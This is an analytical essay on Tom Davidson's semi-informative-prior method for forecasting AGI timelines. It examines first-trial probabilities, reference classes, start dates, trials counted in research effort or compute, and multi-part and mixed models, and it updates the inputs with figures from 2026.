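The table assumes calendar-year trials from 1956 and one virtual success. The column for the start of 2021 has Davidson's figures, apart from the Laplace row, which he calculates separately. The last column shows the probability that someone with the same prior would have assigned in 1956 to AGI arriving by now.

| First-trial probability | AGI by end of 2036, from the start of 2021 | AGI by end of 2036, from the end of 2026 | AGI by end of 2026, from 1956 |
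|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 99% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 59% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 41% |
| 1/200 | 5.7% | 3.6% | 26% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 19% |
| 1/500 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.93% | 6.5% |
| 1/2000 | 0.77% | 0.48% | 3.4% |
| 1/3000 | 0.52% | 0.32% | 2.3% |

Apart from rounding, every forecast from the end of 2026 is 10/16 of the forecast from 2021. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is the number of years left divided by N + 79, where 79 is one less than the 80 years from 1956 to 2036. The divisor stays the same, so each year without AGI lowers the chance by the same amount, which is 0.26 percentage points when the first-trial probability is 1/300.

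The forecast is much more sensitive to the first-trial probability when that probability is low. Raising it 150-fold, from 1/300 to Laplace's 1/2, raises the probability of AGI by 2036 less than fivefold, because 70 failures cap any such forecast at about 12.5%. Lowering it tenfold, to 1/3000, cuts the forecast by a factor of eight. The record of failure alone therefore can't justify a forecast below 1%, which also requires having believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take most of a millennium or longer.

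### Ten technologies at once

A forecaster can check a first-trial probability for AGI for consistency by applying it to every comparable technology now being attempted. A probability that looks modest for AGI alone may look much less so when applied to all of them. Davidson supposes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and asks how many they would be expected to finish in a decade under the prior. The expected number is ten times the chance for each one, even if success in one field makes success in another more likely.

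| First-trial probability | Expected successes in ten years, ten new fields | Expected successes in ten years, ten fields with 70 failed years each |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9.1 | 1.2 |
| 1/50 | 1.7 | 0.78 |
| 1/100 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1/300 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 1/1000 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Laplace's rule fails badly, since it implies that nine out of ten new fields will transform the world within a decade. Davidson expects fewer than half a success per decade, and derives his upper bound of 1/100 from that limit. His stricter limit of a quarter of a success gives a bound of 1/300. Both bounds are about right for fields as old as AI but too loose for new fields, where the same two limits would require bounds of about 1/190 and 1/390.

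The check also depends on what counts as transformative. If the chance of a development on the scale of farming or industrialisation is at most 1/130 a year, forecasters should expect no more than about 0.08 such developments per decade. Ten new fields aiming for developments on that scale would then need first-trial probabilities near 1/1300, which is below Davidson's whole preferred range. He can reasonably answer that most of the ten technologies would matter less than AGI, but that also makes them less comparable to it, and some may warrant higher or lower probabilities. He puts very little weight on the exact numbers. The check rules out 1/2 and casts doubt on 1/50, but it can't be used to choose between 1/300 and 1/1000.

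### The reviewers and the classes left out

Four academics reviewed the full report: the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Davidson credits Hájek and Strasser with the idea of using reference classes to set the number of virtual successes as well as the first-trial probability.

Davidson lists other classes that unnamed reviewers suggested, including hard business problems, the automation of current jobs, milestones in the growth of the world economy, and the time from the first idea of a technology to its realisation. He says he isn't sure what first-trial probabilities these would give.

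We can roughly estimate the first-trial probability from the time between idea and realisation, using the reviewers' own examples. Computers took about a century, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. With one virtual success, a median of 100 years means a first-trial probability of about 1/100 and a 5.6% chance of AGI by 2036. Flight took more than 2,000 years, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, which suggests a first-trial probability of 1/2000 or less and a chance of AGI by 2036 below 0.5%, less than a tenth of the estimate from computers.

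Another suggested reference class was "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. People have achieved one of those six. If they had pursued each for 2,000 years, the first-trial probability would be about 1/10,000, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 0.1%. Davidson's preferred class excludes most of these ambitions by requiring a serious field and experts who think the goal feasible. That is sensible, because a year in which people want teleportation but don't seriously work on it is hardly a trial. But the idea of an artificial mind is also very old, so AGI belongs to both classes, and the forecast depends heavily on the decision to give feasibility more weight than the age of the ambition.

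Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with the complaint that good mathematical papers state the assumptions that matter in the introduction, while others make the reader dig for them. The complaint is partly fair here, because the most important input comes from judgements about four loosely defined classes, each with its own supplementary document. But Davidson states the resulting range near the start, and concedes that words like "ambitious" and "high impact" are vague.

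Halpern thought about 8% was as reasonable as any other single estimate, but he wouldn't bet money on it. He suspected that ten clever people would think of relevant factors that Davidson had missed. He also defended the mathematical conjectures as some evidence of how often breakthroughs happen, although the answer depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Davidson agreed that the report probably misses some considerations and called its results one perspective on AGI timing.

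Halpern's deeper objection was to merging everything into one probability. He would keep a set of weighted priors and choose actions by a rule that accounts for their disagreement. Davidson answered with an example. Investing in AI safety research pays 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing pays 1 in either case. Of five equally weighted priors, four imply that AGI is far away and one implies that it is near. Averaging them gives investment an expected value of 0.6 against 1, so the funder shouldn't invest. Halpern's rule minimizes the largest regret, meaning the most a funder could lose compared with the better choice. That is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so under this rule the funder should invest.

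Davidson defended a single probability as the simplest place to start, and said comparing decision rules would need a much more ambitious report. Halpern is right that an average leaves out useful information. Even within Davidson's preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 runs from 0.9% to 5.6%, and a funder may want to prepare for the higher figure.

### Mathematics in 2026 as a backtest

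Davidson proposed testing the method on past projects but didn't run the test. A fair test would have to select projects by what people were attempting at some earlier date, because selecting famous inventions would leave out the failures, as his list of successes does.

The closest thing to such a test since then comes from mathematics, where people publish lists of problems before anyone solves them. *Q* (2026), an August study by the AI evaluation group METR, examines how much AI has sped up discovery and suggests counting solutions to problems on lists such as David Hilbert's and the Millennium Prize Problems. METR called this a crude measure and judged that mathematics had probably accelerated, though this was hard to benchmark, and the acceleration became much clearer that autumn.

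The pseudonymous writer djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in any one year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis.

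At a fixed rate of 1/170 a year, the expected number of solutions from 100 problems in six months is 0.3, about a hundredth of the 32 observed. If the problems were independent, the chance of seeing 32 would be less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. The same rate was roughly right for the 34 years to 2025, over which it predicts about 18 solutions from 100 problems and the actual number was below 32.

Part of that factor may come from the difference between the samples. Bergal used conjectures listed on Wikipedia, many from earlier centuries, and measured survival by the age of the conjecture. djbinder used the problems most discussed in papers and counted solutions by calendar date. Much-discussed problems attract more effort, and AI companies have an obvious reason to try the famous ones first. The 32% is therefore probably too high for an ordinary notable conjecture.

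A broader sample still shows a large break from the rate of 1/170 per problem per year. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an October release for which OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems to a model. Of the 372 results in the release, 63% were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. The full solutions, about 234 in all, covered 6% of the problems posed. At 1/170 per problem per year, solving that many would have taken about ten years. The results included 90 of the problems on an AI-compiled list of the top 500.

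Spreading the starting weight over many values of p wouldn't have helped, because the rate itself changed. Such a spread represents uncertainty about which fixed rate is correct, and centuries of solved and unsolved conjectures had already narrowed that down. A survival curve sorted by age is also poorly suited to detecting changes in the rate, because it mixes conjectures from different centuries. The close exponential fit showed that old conjectures had been about as likely to be solved as young ones, but it didn't guarantee that the next decade would resemble the last.

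The test is therefore stronger evidence against the fixed yearly chance than against any particular first-trial probability. Putting the new rate into the prior for AGI would also be a mistake. Resolving 32% of problems in six months corresponds to about 54% a year, and using that as the first-trial probability would roughly reproduce Laplace's 50% for 1956 and its faults. AI systems produced most of the new solutions, so those solutions are evidence of how capable AI has become, which Davidson's isolated forecaster isn't allowed to see.

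A forecaster in isolation could still have known that a calendar year is a poor measure of effort. Leech and colleagues report that each result in OpenAI's release took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that price, one company can make a larger number of serious attempts on open problems in a few weeks than mathematicians once made in years, yet under the 1/170 rate all of those attempts count as a fraction of one trial.

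## Choosing the start date and what counts as an attempt

The forecasts so far count calendar years since 1956, but a forecaster could choose a different start date or unit. Starting in 1945 gives 81 failures instead of 70, and counting each 1% increase in computing power as an attempt gives thousands. Changing the start date has little effect when the first-trial probability is low, but changing the unit can double or more than double the estimated chance of AGI by 2036.

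### What a start date does

Davidson defines the start date as a time before which the absence of AGI is hardly any evidence about the chances afterwards. The forecaster assigns the first-trial probability to the first year after that date and counts each later year without AGI as a failure. He compares five dates:

- **5000 BC:** people have tried to automate parts of their work for as long as societies have existed, and AGI would automate all of it.
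- **1650:** philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols at roughly this time.
- **1945:** the first digital computer.
- **1956:** the Dartmouth conference.
- **2000:** computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable at roughly this time, in the sense that $1 billion could buy machines performing 10¹⁵ operations a second.

These are his forecasts of AGI by the end of 2036, made from the start of 2021 with calendar-year trials and one virtual success.

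| First-trial probability | 5000 BC | 1650 | 1945 | 1956 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.23% | 3.7% | 11% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 0.22% | 3.3% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 0.22% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 0.20% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

From the end of 2026, every figure is again 10/16 as large.

The bottom rows hardly change between 1945 and 2000 because the start date affects only the divisor in the forecast for 2036. The divisor is β, the number of virtual failures (299 for a first-trial probability of 1/300), plus the years from the start date to 2036. Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 reduces the divisor by 44. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the divisor drops from 129 to 85 and the forecast rises by half. With 1/1000, it drops from 1,079 to 1,035 and the forecast rises by only about 4%.

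A late start date matters most when the first-trial probability is high. In Davidson's calculation, Laplace's rule gives a 43% chance of AGI by 2036 if the count starts in 2000, and 20% if it starts in 1956. The argument for starting in 2000 is that nobody had enough computing power to succeed earlier, but this relies on a view about what AGI requires, which the isolated forecaster isn't supposed to have. After any breakthrough, a forecaster could also restart the count by arguing that all earlier attempts lacked an essential ingredient, and one who kept doing this would never learn from failure.

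### Why ancient years should count for less

The 5000 BC column is close to 0.2% in every row because 7,000 failures outweigh any starting estimate. Starting in 5000 BC also means treating a year in the Bronze Age as just as likely to produce AGI as a year now, which is absurd. Davidson therefore discounts early years by weighting each year by one of three measures: world population, the percentage growth of the world economy, or technological progress, for which he uses growth in French GDP per person. He uses France because it has usable records and was near the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. He scales the weights so that the average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial.

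| | Population | Economic growth | Technological progress | No trials before 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials from 5000 BC to 1956 | 168 | 220 | 139 | 0 |
| AGI by 2036, starting at 1/2 | 6.4% | 5.3% | 7.3% | 20% |
| AGI by 2036, starting at 1/100 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| AGI by 2036, starting at 1/300 | 2.9% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| AGI by 2036, starting at 1/1000 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

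Weighting years by technological progress reduces the nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 to about 140 to 220 trials, so the average year in that period counts for 2% or 3% of a modern one. At the low end of that range, starting in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives the same forecast as starting in 1956 with 1/439. This changes the probability by less than the factor of three by which Davidson thinks reasonable people could differ about the 1/300. From the end of 2026, it lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 1.9%.

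The ancient years matter more for forecasters who start with a high estimate. Even Laplace's starting estimate of 1/2 gives at most 7.3% in the table, because no starting estimate is high enough to offset the discounted failures.

Once a forecaster discounts ancient years for containing little research, it is hard to go on treating 1970 and 2026 as equal.

### Counting research

One of Davidson's alternatives to counting each calendar year as a trial is to count each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. A rise from 10,000 to 10,100 researcher-years is one trial, and so is a rise from 1,000,000 to 1,010,000. He uses percentages because the forecaster doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI needs. Treating each researcher-year as a trial would put a large share of all attempts in the near future, because the field is growing so fast. Under Laplace's rule,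 that definition gives a 71% chance, as of the start of 2021, of AGI by 2036.

Percentages also fit a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δLAᵠ.

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if they leave only the harder problems. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate, so Jones concluded that φ is below 1. If φ is below 1, the level of technology grows as a fixed power of total researcher-years, so each 1% increase in the total improves technology by the same percentage, however old the field is.

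Davidson also assumes that each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which he admits is not a trivial assumption. A forecaster could instead give the same chance to each improvement of a fixed absolute size, and Jones's model doesn't determine which is right.

The calculation starts from the calendar-year prior and converts it.

1. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate g, the accumulated total soon grows at the same rate, and each year contains ln(1 + g)/ln(1.01) trials. Growth of 4.3% a year gives 4.23 trials, and 11% gives 10.49.
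2. Davidson takes the calendar-year estimate to describe a typical field, growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. The 299 virtual failures therefore become 299 × 4.23 = 1,265.
3. AI research has grown faster, at about 11% a year. The 64 years to the start of 2021 contain 671 failed trials, and the 16 years to the end of 2036 contain 168 more.
4. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 168/(1,265 + 671 + 168), or 8.0%.

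This is nearly double the 4.2% from calendar years, because one year of AI research counts as two and a half years in a typical field. If growth has stayed at 11%, the forecast from the end of 2026 is 5.0%, based on 734 failures so far and 105 trials to come.

The growth rates are rough estimates. The 11% growth rate comes from a count of peer-reviewed papers, while Davidson's sources suggested 3% to 21% for the number of researchers. Those rates would put the 2021 forecast between 3.2% and 11%. If a typical field grows at 8.6% instead of 4.3%, the forecast falls to 5.1%. Faster growth in AI research raises the forecast less than proportionally because it adds past failures as well as future chances. At any constant growth rate, the 2021 forecast stays below 16/80, or 20%.

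Exponential growth in the number of AI researchers also has to stop, since most of humanity would otherwise end up working on AI. When the number levels off, each further 1% increase in total researcher-years takes longer than the last. In one of Davidson's examples, the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, and there is a 41% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years. The count is therefore more useful for forecasting the next decade than the distant future.

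A count of human researchers may already miss much of the effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that AI agents take on hours of work at a time. This doesn't mean that they do eight times as much research, and nobody has a good way to convert one into the other. In the formula, growth of 11% a year would multiply total research effort by 2.8 by the end of 2036, which gives the 5.0% chance of AGI. If AI labour raised that multiple to ten, the chance would be 10%, and if it raised it to a hundred, 19%.

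### Counting computing power

Davidson's other alternative is to count each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop a single AI system as an attempt. Computing is measured in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. He adapts the same growth model by replacing researchers with increases in computing. Ideally he would count all the computing that goes into AI research, but the largest single run is easier to measure and forecast.

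At 1% per trial, a tenfold increase contains ln(10)/ln(1.01), or about 231, trials. Converting the starting estimate from research to computing is harder. Davidson uses an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or between five and six halvings. At 11% a year, total research effort would have doubled about once in that time. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing, so the starting estimate becomes 1,265 × 5, or about 6,300 virtual failures.

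The record of failures starts with the computing that $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020, the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 10¹¹, which gives 11 tenfold increases in the computing $1 could buy. The largest known training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million, and this higher spending adds another 6.7. The total of 17.7 tenfold increases in computing counts as about 4,090 failed trials.

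For 2036 Davidson assumed that prices would fall another hundredfold. His low forecast had the largest run costing $100 million, 22 times as much as GPT-3. Together these make 3.3 tenfold increases, or 772 trials, so the chance of AGI is

772/(6,325 + 4,087 + 772) = 6.9%.

His high forecast, $100 billion, gives 6.3 tenfold increases and about 12%.

Measured in tenfold increases, the starting estimate is 27.3 and the record to 2020 is 17.7, so k more tenfold increases have a k/(45 + k) chance of producing AGI. The choice of $1 as the starting amount hardly matters here, because starting from $100 would remove two tenfold increases from the record and raise the low forecast only from 6.9% to 7.2%.

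### The inputs in late 2026

Davidson called the $100 million forecast conservative, and spending passed it more than ten years early. By 2024 the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Epoch AI. In Epoch's mid-2026 listing, the largest known training run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Run | Cost | Computing, in FLOP | Tenfold increases since GPT-3 |
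|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | $4.6 million | 3 × 10²³ | 0 |
| Grok 4, largest known by mid-2026 | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 |
| Low forecast for 2036 | $100 million | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 |
| Middle forecast for 2036 | $1 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 |
| High forecast for 2036 | $100 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁹ | 6.3 |

The largest run has therefore used nearly as much computing as the low forecast implied for 2036, about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 7% chance of AGI by 2036 was the chance that AGI would arrive by the time someone used that much, and nearly all of those trials have now failed.

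With Grok 4 included, the record covers 20.9 tenfold increases, and the chance of AGI from k more is k/(48.2 + k). That chance is 2.0% for one more, 4.0% for two and 5.9% for three, so each adds about two percentage points.

The number of tenfold increases in training computation over the next ten years depends mostly on spending. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and it expects both trends to continue through 2030. Four more years at that pace would add 2.8 tenfold increases and raise the cost of the largest training run to tens of billions of dollars. If spending then levelled off and the price of computation kept falling at the rate Davidson assumed, there would be about 3.5 tenfold increases by the end of 2036. That gives a 6.9% chance of AGI,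 the same as his low forecast from 2021, because faster growth in computation has made up for the years that have passed since then.

Continuing the fivefold growth for the whole decade would raise the chance to 13%, but such growth is unrealistic. If costs grew 3.5 times a year, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $28 trillion in 2036.

The isolated forecaster was supposed to receive these figures every year. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, points out that AI companies now usually keep them secret for competitive reasons. The true record may therefore be well above 5 × 10²⁶.

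### When algorithms drive progress

Figures that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 cast doubt on computing as a measure of effort. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan credits fast algorithmic progress and argues that the amount of computing used in training is no longer a good enough indicator of what a model can do.

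Davidson's count of trials goes up only when someone breaks the record for the largest training run, so a model that advances the state of the art with 10²⁶ FLOP adds no trials. By this measure, most of Anthropic's 2026 releases weren't attempts, because they used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

Kaplan's data also include three successive versions of Claude Sonnet that predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from later training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This is strong evidence against judging models by pretraining alone, but weaker evidence against counting compute, because a full count would include the compute used for reinforcement learning.

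Algorithms and computing are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithms that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Where this happens, some of the progress credited to algorithms required more computing. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also said that computing remains an important basis for AI research, but he expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

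One way to include algorithms is to multiply computing by algorithmic efficiency and count each 1% increase in the product as an attempt. The ImageNet figures imply that efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. Suppose, for illustration, that it has tripled every year since 2020 and will keep doing so. This adds 2.9 tenfold increases to the record and 4.8 to the next ten years, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 6.9% to 14%. That is probably too high, because the starting estimate of 27.3 tenfold increases was for computing alone. Someone who expected algorithms to contribute would have started with a larger estimate for the combined product. If they had doubled it, the forecast would be 9.6%. With these numbers, including algorithms raises the forecast, but at most about twofold.

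Counting only the largest run also leaves out much of the computing. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that presumably pays for serving customers, but it also pays for the experiments behind each new model, which Davidson's count excludes.

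Davidson suggests defining a trial by a combination of researchers and computing, but leaves open how to set the first-trial probability. Counting efficiency directly would break his rules, because measuring it requires looking at what AI systems can do with a given amount of computing.

### When the forecaster is confident of an end-point

After a record of 20.9 tenfold increases, the median of the computing forecast is another 48.2 tenfold increases away, at about 10⁷⁵ FLOP. Many people would call that absurd because they think a much smaller amount would almost certainly be enough. The usual candidate is the amount of computation in evolution, which produced human intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, then Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of animal life performed the equivalent of about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

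A semi-informative prior can't make good use of such an end-point. Davidson's example is someone who is sure that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% confident that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each tenfold increase is one trial, and the prior has one virtual success and β virtual failures, the chance of still having no AGI after 20 trials is β/(β + 20), which is 10% when β is about 2.2. The median then comes after only 2.2 of the 20 tenfold increases.

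A log-uniform distribution gives every tenfold increase the same probability, here 4.5%, and keeps the other 10% for amounts above 10⁴⁰.

| Computing reached, in FLOP | AGI by then, semi-informative prior | AGI by then, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 31% | 4.5% |
| 10²³ | 57% | 14% |
| 10²⁵ | 69% | 23% |
| 10³⁰ | 82% | 45% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 90% | 90% |

The semi-informative prior implies that AGI would probably need less than 10²³ FLOP, although the forecaster said nothing to suggest this. Because the prior's tail declines so slowly, it can leave little probability beyond the end-point only by putting most of the probability right at the start. Greater confidence in the end-point makes this worse. With 95% confidence instead of 90%, the chance of success in the first tenfold increase rises from 31% to 49%. The same thing happens with dates, for example when someone feels sure that AGI will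 arrive by 2040.

Under the log-uniform distribution, each failure raises the chance that the next tenfold increase will succeed, because less of the range is left. Davidson's version runs from 10²¹ FLOP, roughly enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks of testing, to 10⁴¹ FLOP, the estimate for evolution, with 20% of the probability set aside for larger amounts. Each tenfold increase in that range starts with a 4% chance. The chance for the next one rose to 4.4% after GPT-3 and 5.2% after Grok 4.

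He averages this with the research-based forecast and two others based on biological figures. In the lifetime version, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the computation in a human brain over its first 30 years, and failures count from 1956. In the evolution version, it has a 50% chance of arriving by 10⁴¹ FLOP, and failures count only from 10²¹ FLOP. The last column below assumes 3.5 more tenfold increases by the end of 2036.

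| Method | From 2021, low spending | From 2021, high spending | From the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted from research | 7.0% | 13% | 6.9% |
| Lifetime | 8.9% | 16% | 8.3% |
| Evolution | 13% | 22% | 12% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% | 18% |
| Average | 11% | 20% | 11% |

The evolution version gives a higher chance of AGI than the lifetime version, even though it is based on a much higher estimate of the computing AGI needs. This is because of the late start, which leaves the evolution version with only 5.7 tenfold increases in computing to count as failures. The lifetime version, in which AGI was expected by about the size of GPT-3, has a much longer record of failures.

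The log-uniform distribution is the better choice for someone who believes in an end-point, but the forecast then depends heavily on where the end-point is. If it were 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 30% instead of 18%. Cotra's figure covers only the computation inside nervous systems, and a search that also had to simulate bodies and environments would need more. The share of probability set aside for larger amounts matters too, especially late in the range. Without it, AGI would be certain to arrive during the last tenfold increase if all the earlier ones had failed to produce it.

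## Allowing for several steps, rival models and impossibility

With a single beta prior, the chance of AGI is highest in the first year after the start date and falls after that. Counting calendar years from 1956 therefore makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI to arrive. This is hard to believe, because AGI surely needs many inventions and the field had only just begun. Davidson accepts the objection and agrees that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957.

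Starting the count later is a crude way to allow for an early period when AGI was impossible. Starting in 1966 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated at the end of 2026, from 2.6% to 2.7%. The method is crude because the true chance wouldn't have jumped from zero to its highest value in a single year.

### Several parts, each with its own prior

Davidson's better repair is to suppose that AGI requires k separate parts. These might be abilities, such as vision and planning, or breakthroughs. Each part has its own unknown yearly chance of success, researchers work on all of them from 1956, and the difficulty of one part reveals nothing about the difficulty of another. With one virtual success and β virtual failures, a given part is finished within t years with probability t/(β + t). The parts are independent, so the chance that all k are finished is

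(t/(β + t))ᵏ.

Adding parts while keeping β the same would only make AGI harder. To isolate their effect on the forecast's shape, Davidson holds the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at about 25% and makes each part easier as the number of parts grows. With two parts, each needs a 50% chance within 100 years, so β is 100. The chance of finishing both in 1957 is then about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 300 in the original model.

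Differentiating the formula gives the probability per year,

kβtᵏ⁻¹/(β + t)ᵏ⁺¹,

which is highest at t = (k − 1)β/2. With two parts, this is 50 years after the start. As k grows, kβ approaches 100 × ln 4, or about 139, and the formula approaches e^(−139/t), which peaks after 69 years and has a median of 200.

| Number of parts | β for each part | Most likely year, seen from 1956 | Median, seen from 1956 | AGI by end of 2036, from the end of 2026 |
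|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1957 | 2256 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 100 | 2006 | 2197 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 15 | 2023 | 2163 | 4.2% |
| Very many | near 0 | 2025 | 2156 | 4.5% |

Requiring more parts raises the forecast for 2036 because the total probability for the century is fixed, so any probability taken from the early decades has to go to later ones. With two parts, the yearly chance overtakes the one-part model's in 1989. Davidson's own figures, as of the start of 2021, are 4.2% for one part, 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred.

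In 1990, someone using the two-part model would have called 2006 the most likely year for AGI to arrive. Now that this peak has passed, the next year is again the most likely one. Each year without AGI rules out one date and scales up the probability of all the remaining dates by the same factor, so the rest of the curve keeps its shape, and past the peak it slopes downward. Even with very many parts, the peak comes after 69 years, and 70 have gone by. These results assume a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years. If the chance were 10%, the two-part model would peak in 2064.

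### How many parts are left?

The forecast barely changes because the isolated forecaster knows only that AGI is unfinished, not how many parts remain. After 70 years, the two-part model gives a 58% chance that only one part is left and a 42% chance that both are. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.6% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. Weighted by those chances, they average to the 3.4% in the table, nearly all of which comes from the first case.

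Davidson also simulated a sequential model, in which researchers can start a step only after finishing the one before, and can finish at most one per trial. With the 100-year total again held fixed, this keeps the chance of AGI low for longer and then raises it more. With ten steps, the yearly chance overtakes that of the original model after about 50 years, and from then on the two stay within a factor of about two. The rise is larger partly because researchers may have started a late step only recently and so have a very short record of failing at it, whereas in the first model they have been failing at every unfinished part since 1956.

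Both models produce much lower forecasts when the forecaster claims to know what remains to be done. Davidson calculates the case where several independent parts are unfinished at the start of 2021, each with Laplace's generous starting chance of 1/2.

| Parts known to be unfinished | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by end of 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

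He leaves these figures out of his estimate because they require a judgement about the state of AI. They also depend heavily on the independence assumption. If AGI had needed 1,000 parts and researchers had finished 997 of them, the forecast would still be 0.8%, because the model doesn't use progress on the other parts to estimate the chance of finishing the last three. If all 1,000 parts instead shared one unknown yearly chance of being finished, finishing 997 in 64 years would imply a chance of nearly 9% a year for each, and a probability of about 45% that the last three would all be done by 2036.

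The same problem affects arguments that reach a tiny probability of AGI by multiplying the probabilities of many requirements. Someone might list ten conditions, such as better algorithms, cheaper chips and no major war, give each a 60% chance, and get 0.6% for all ten. But the conditions are probably correlated. For example, each might have a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, each condition still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is 17%.

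Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier conditions have been met. This is hard to do well, because by the tenth condition the forecaster has to imagine a world in which the first nine have been met and raise the tenth probability accordingly. A list also tends to leave out substitutes, such as a more efficient algorithm that makes up for a shortage of chips. Still, the people who multiply are right that requiring many conditions lowers the probability a lot, even when the conditions tend to be met together. In the example, 17% is far below 60%.

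### Weighing rival models

A forecaster who can't decide between two models can use both, giving each a starting weight and then updating the weights by Bayes' rule, as with the values of p.

Two models with first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 each have one virtual success and half the weight in 1956. The probability of 64 failures in a row is 99/163, or 61%, under the first model and 999/1,063, or 94%, under the second. By the start of 2021 their weights are therefore 39% and 61%. The forecast probability of AI arriving by 2036 is 4.4%, compared with 5.2% if the weights were fixed. The correction is larger when the models disagree more. Davidson adds a third model that starts at 1/10, and its weight falls from a third to 7%. Updating the weights then lowers the average forecast from 9.5% to 5.4%.

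Davidson at first thought this step was optional, but then found that fixed weights lead to contradictions. In his example, Alex has two theories about a button: either each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, or it never makes one. Alex gives each theory half the weight and never changes the weights, so he always gives the next press a 25% chance of making a sound. This implies a 42% chance that three presses in a row are silent. But Alex also thinks there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of three silent presses must be at least 50%. Someone who spotted this could offer him a set of bets on which he would lose money whatever happened.

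Mixing models makes the forecast respond slightly faster to failure, because failures change the weights on the models as well as the estimate within each one. Davidson finds that raising the number of virtual successes by about 0.15 or 0.2 is enough to restore the old speed.

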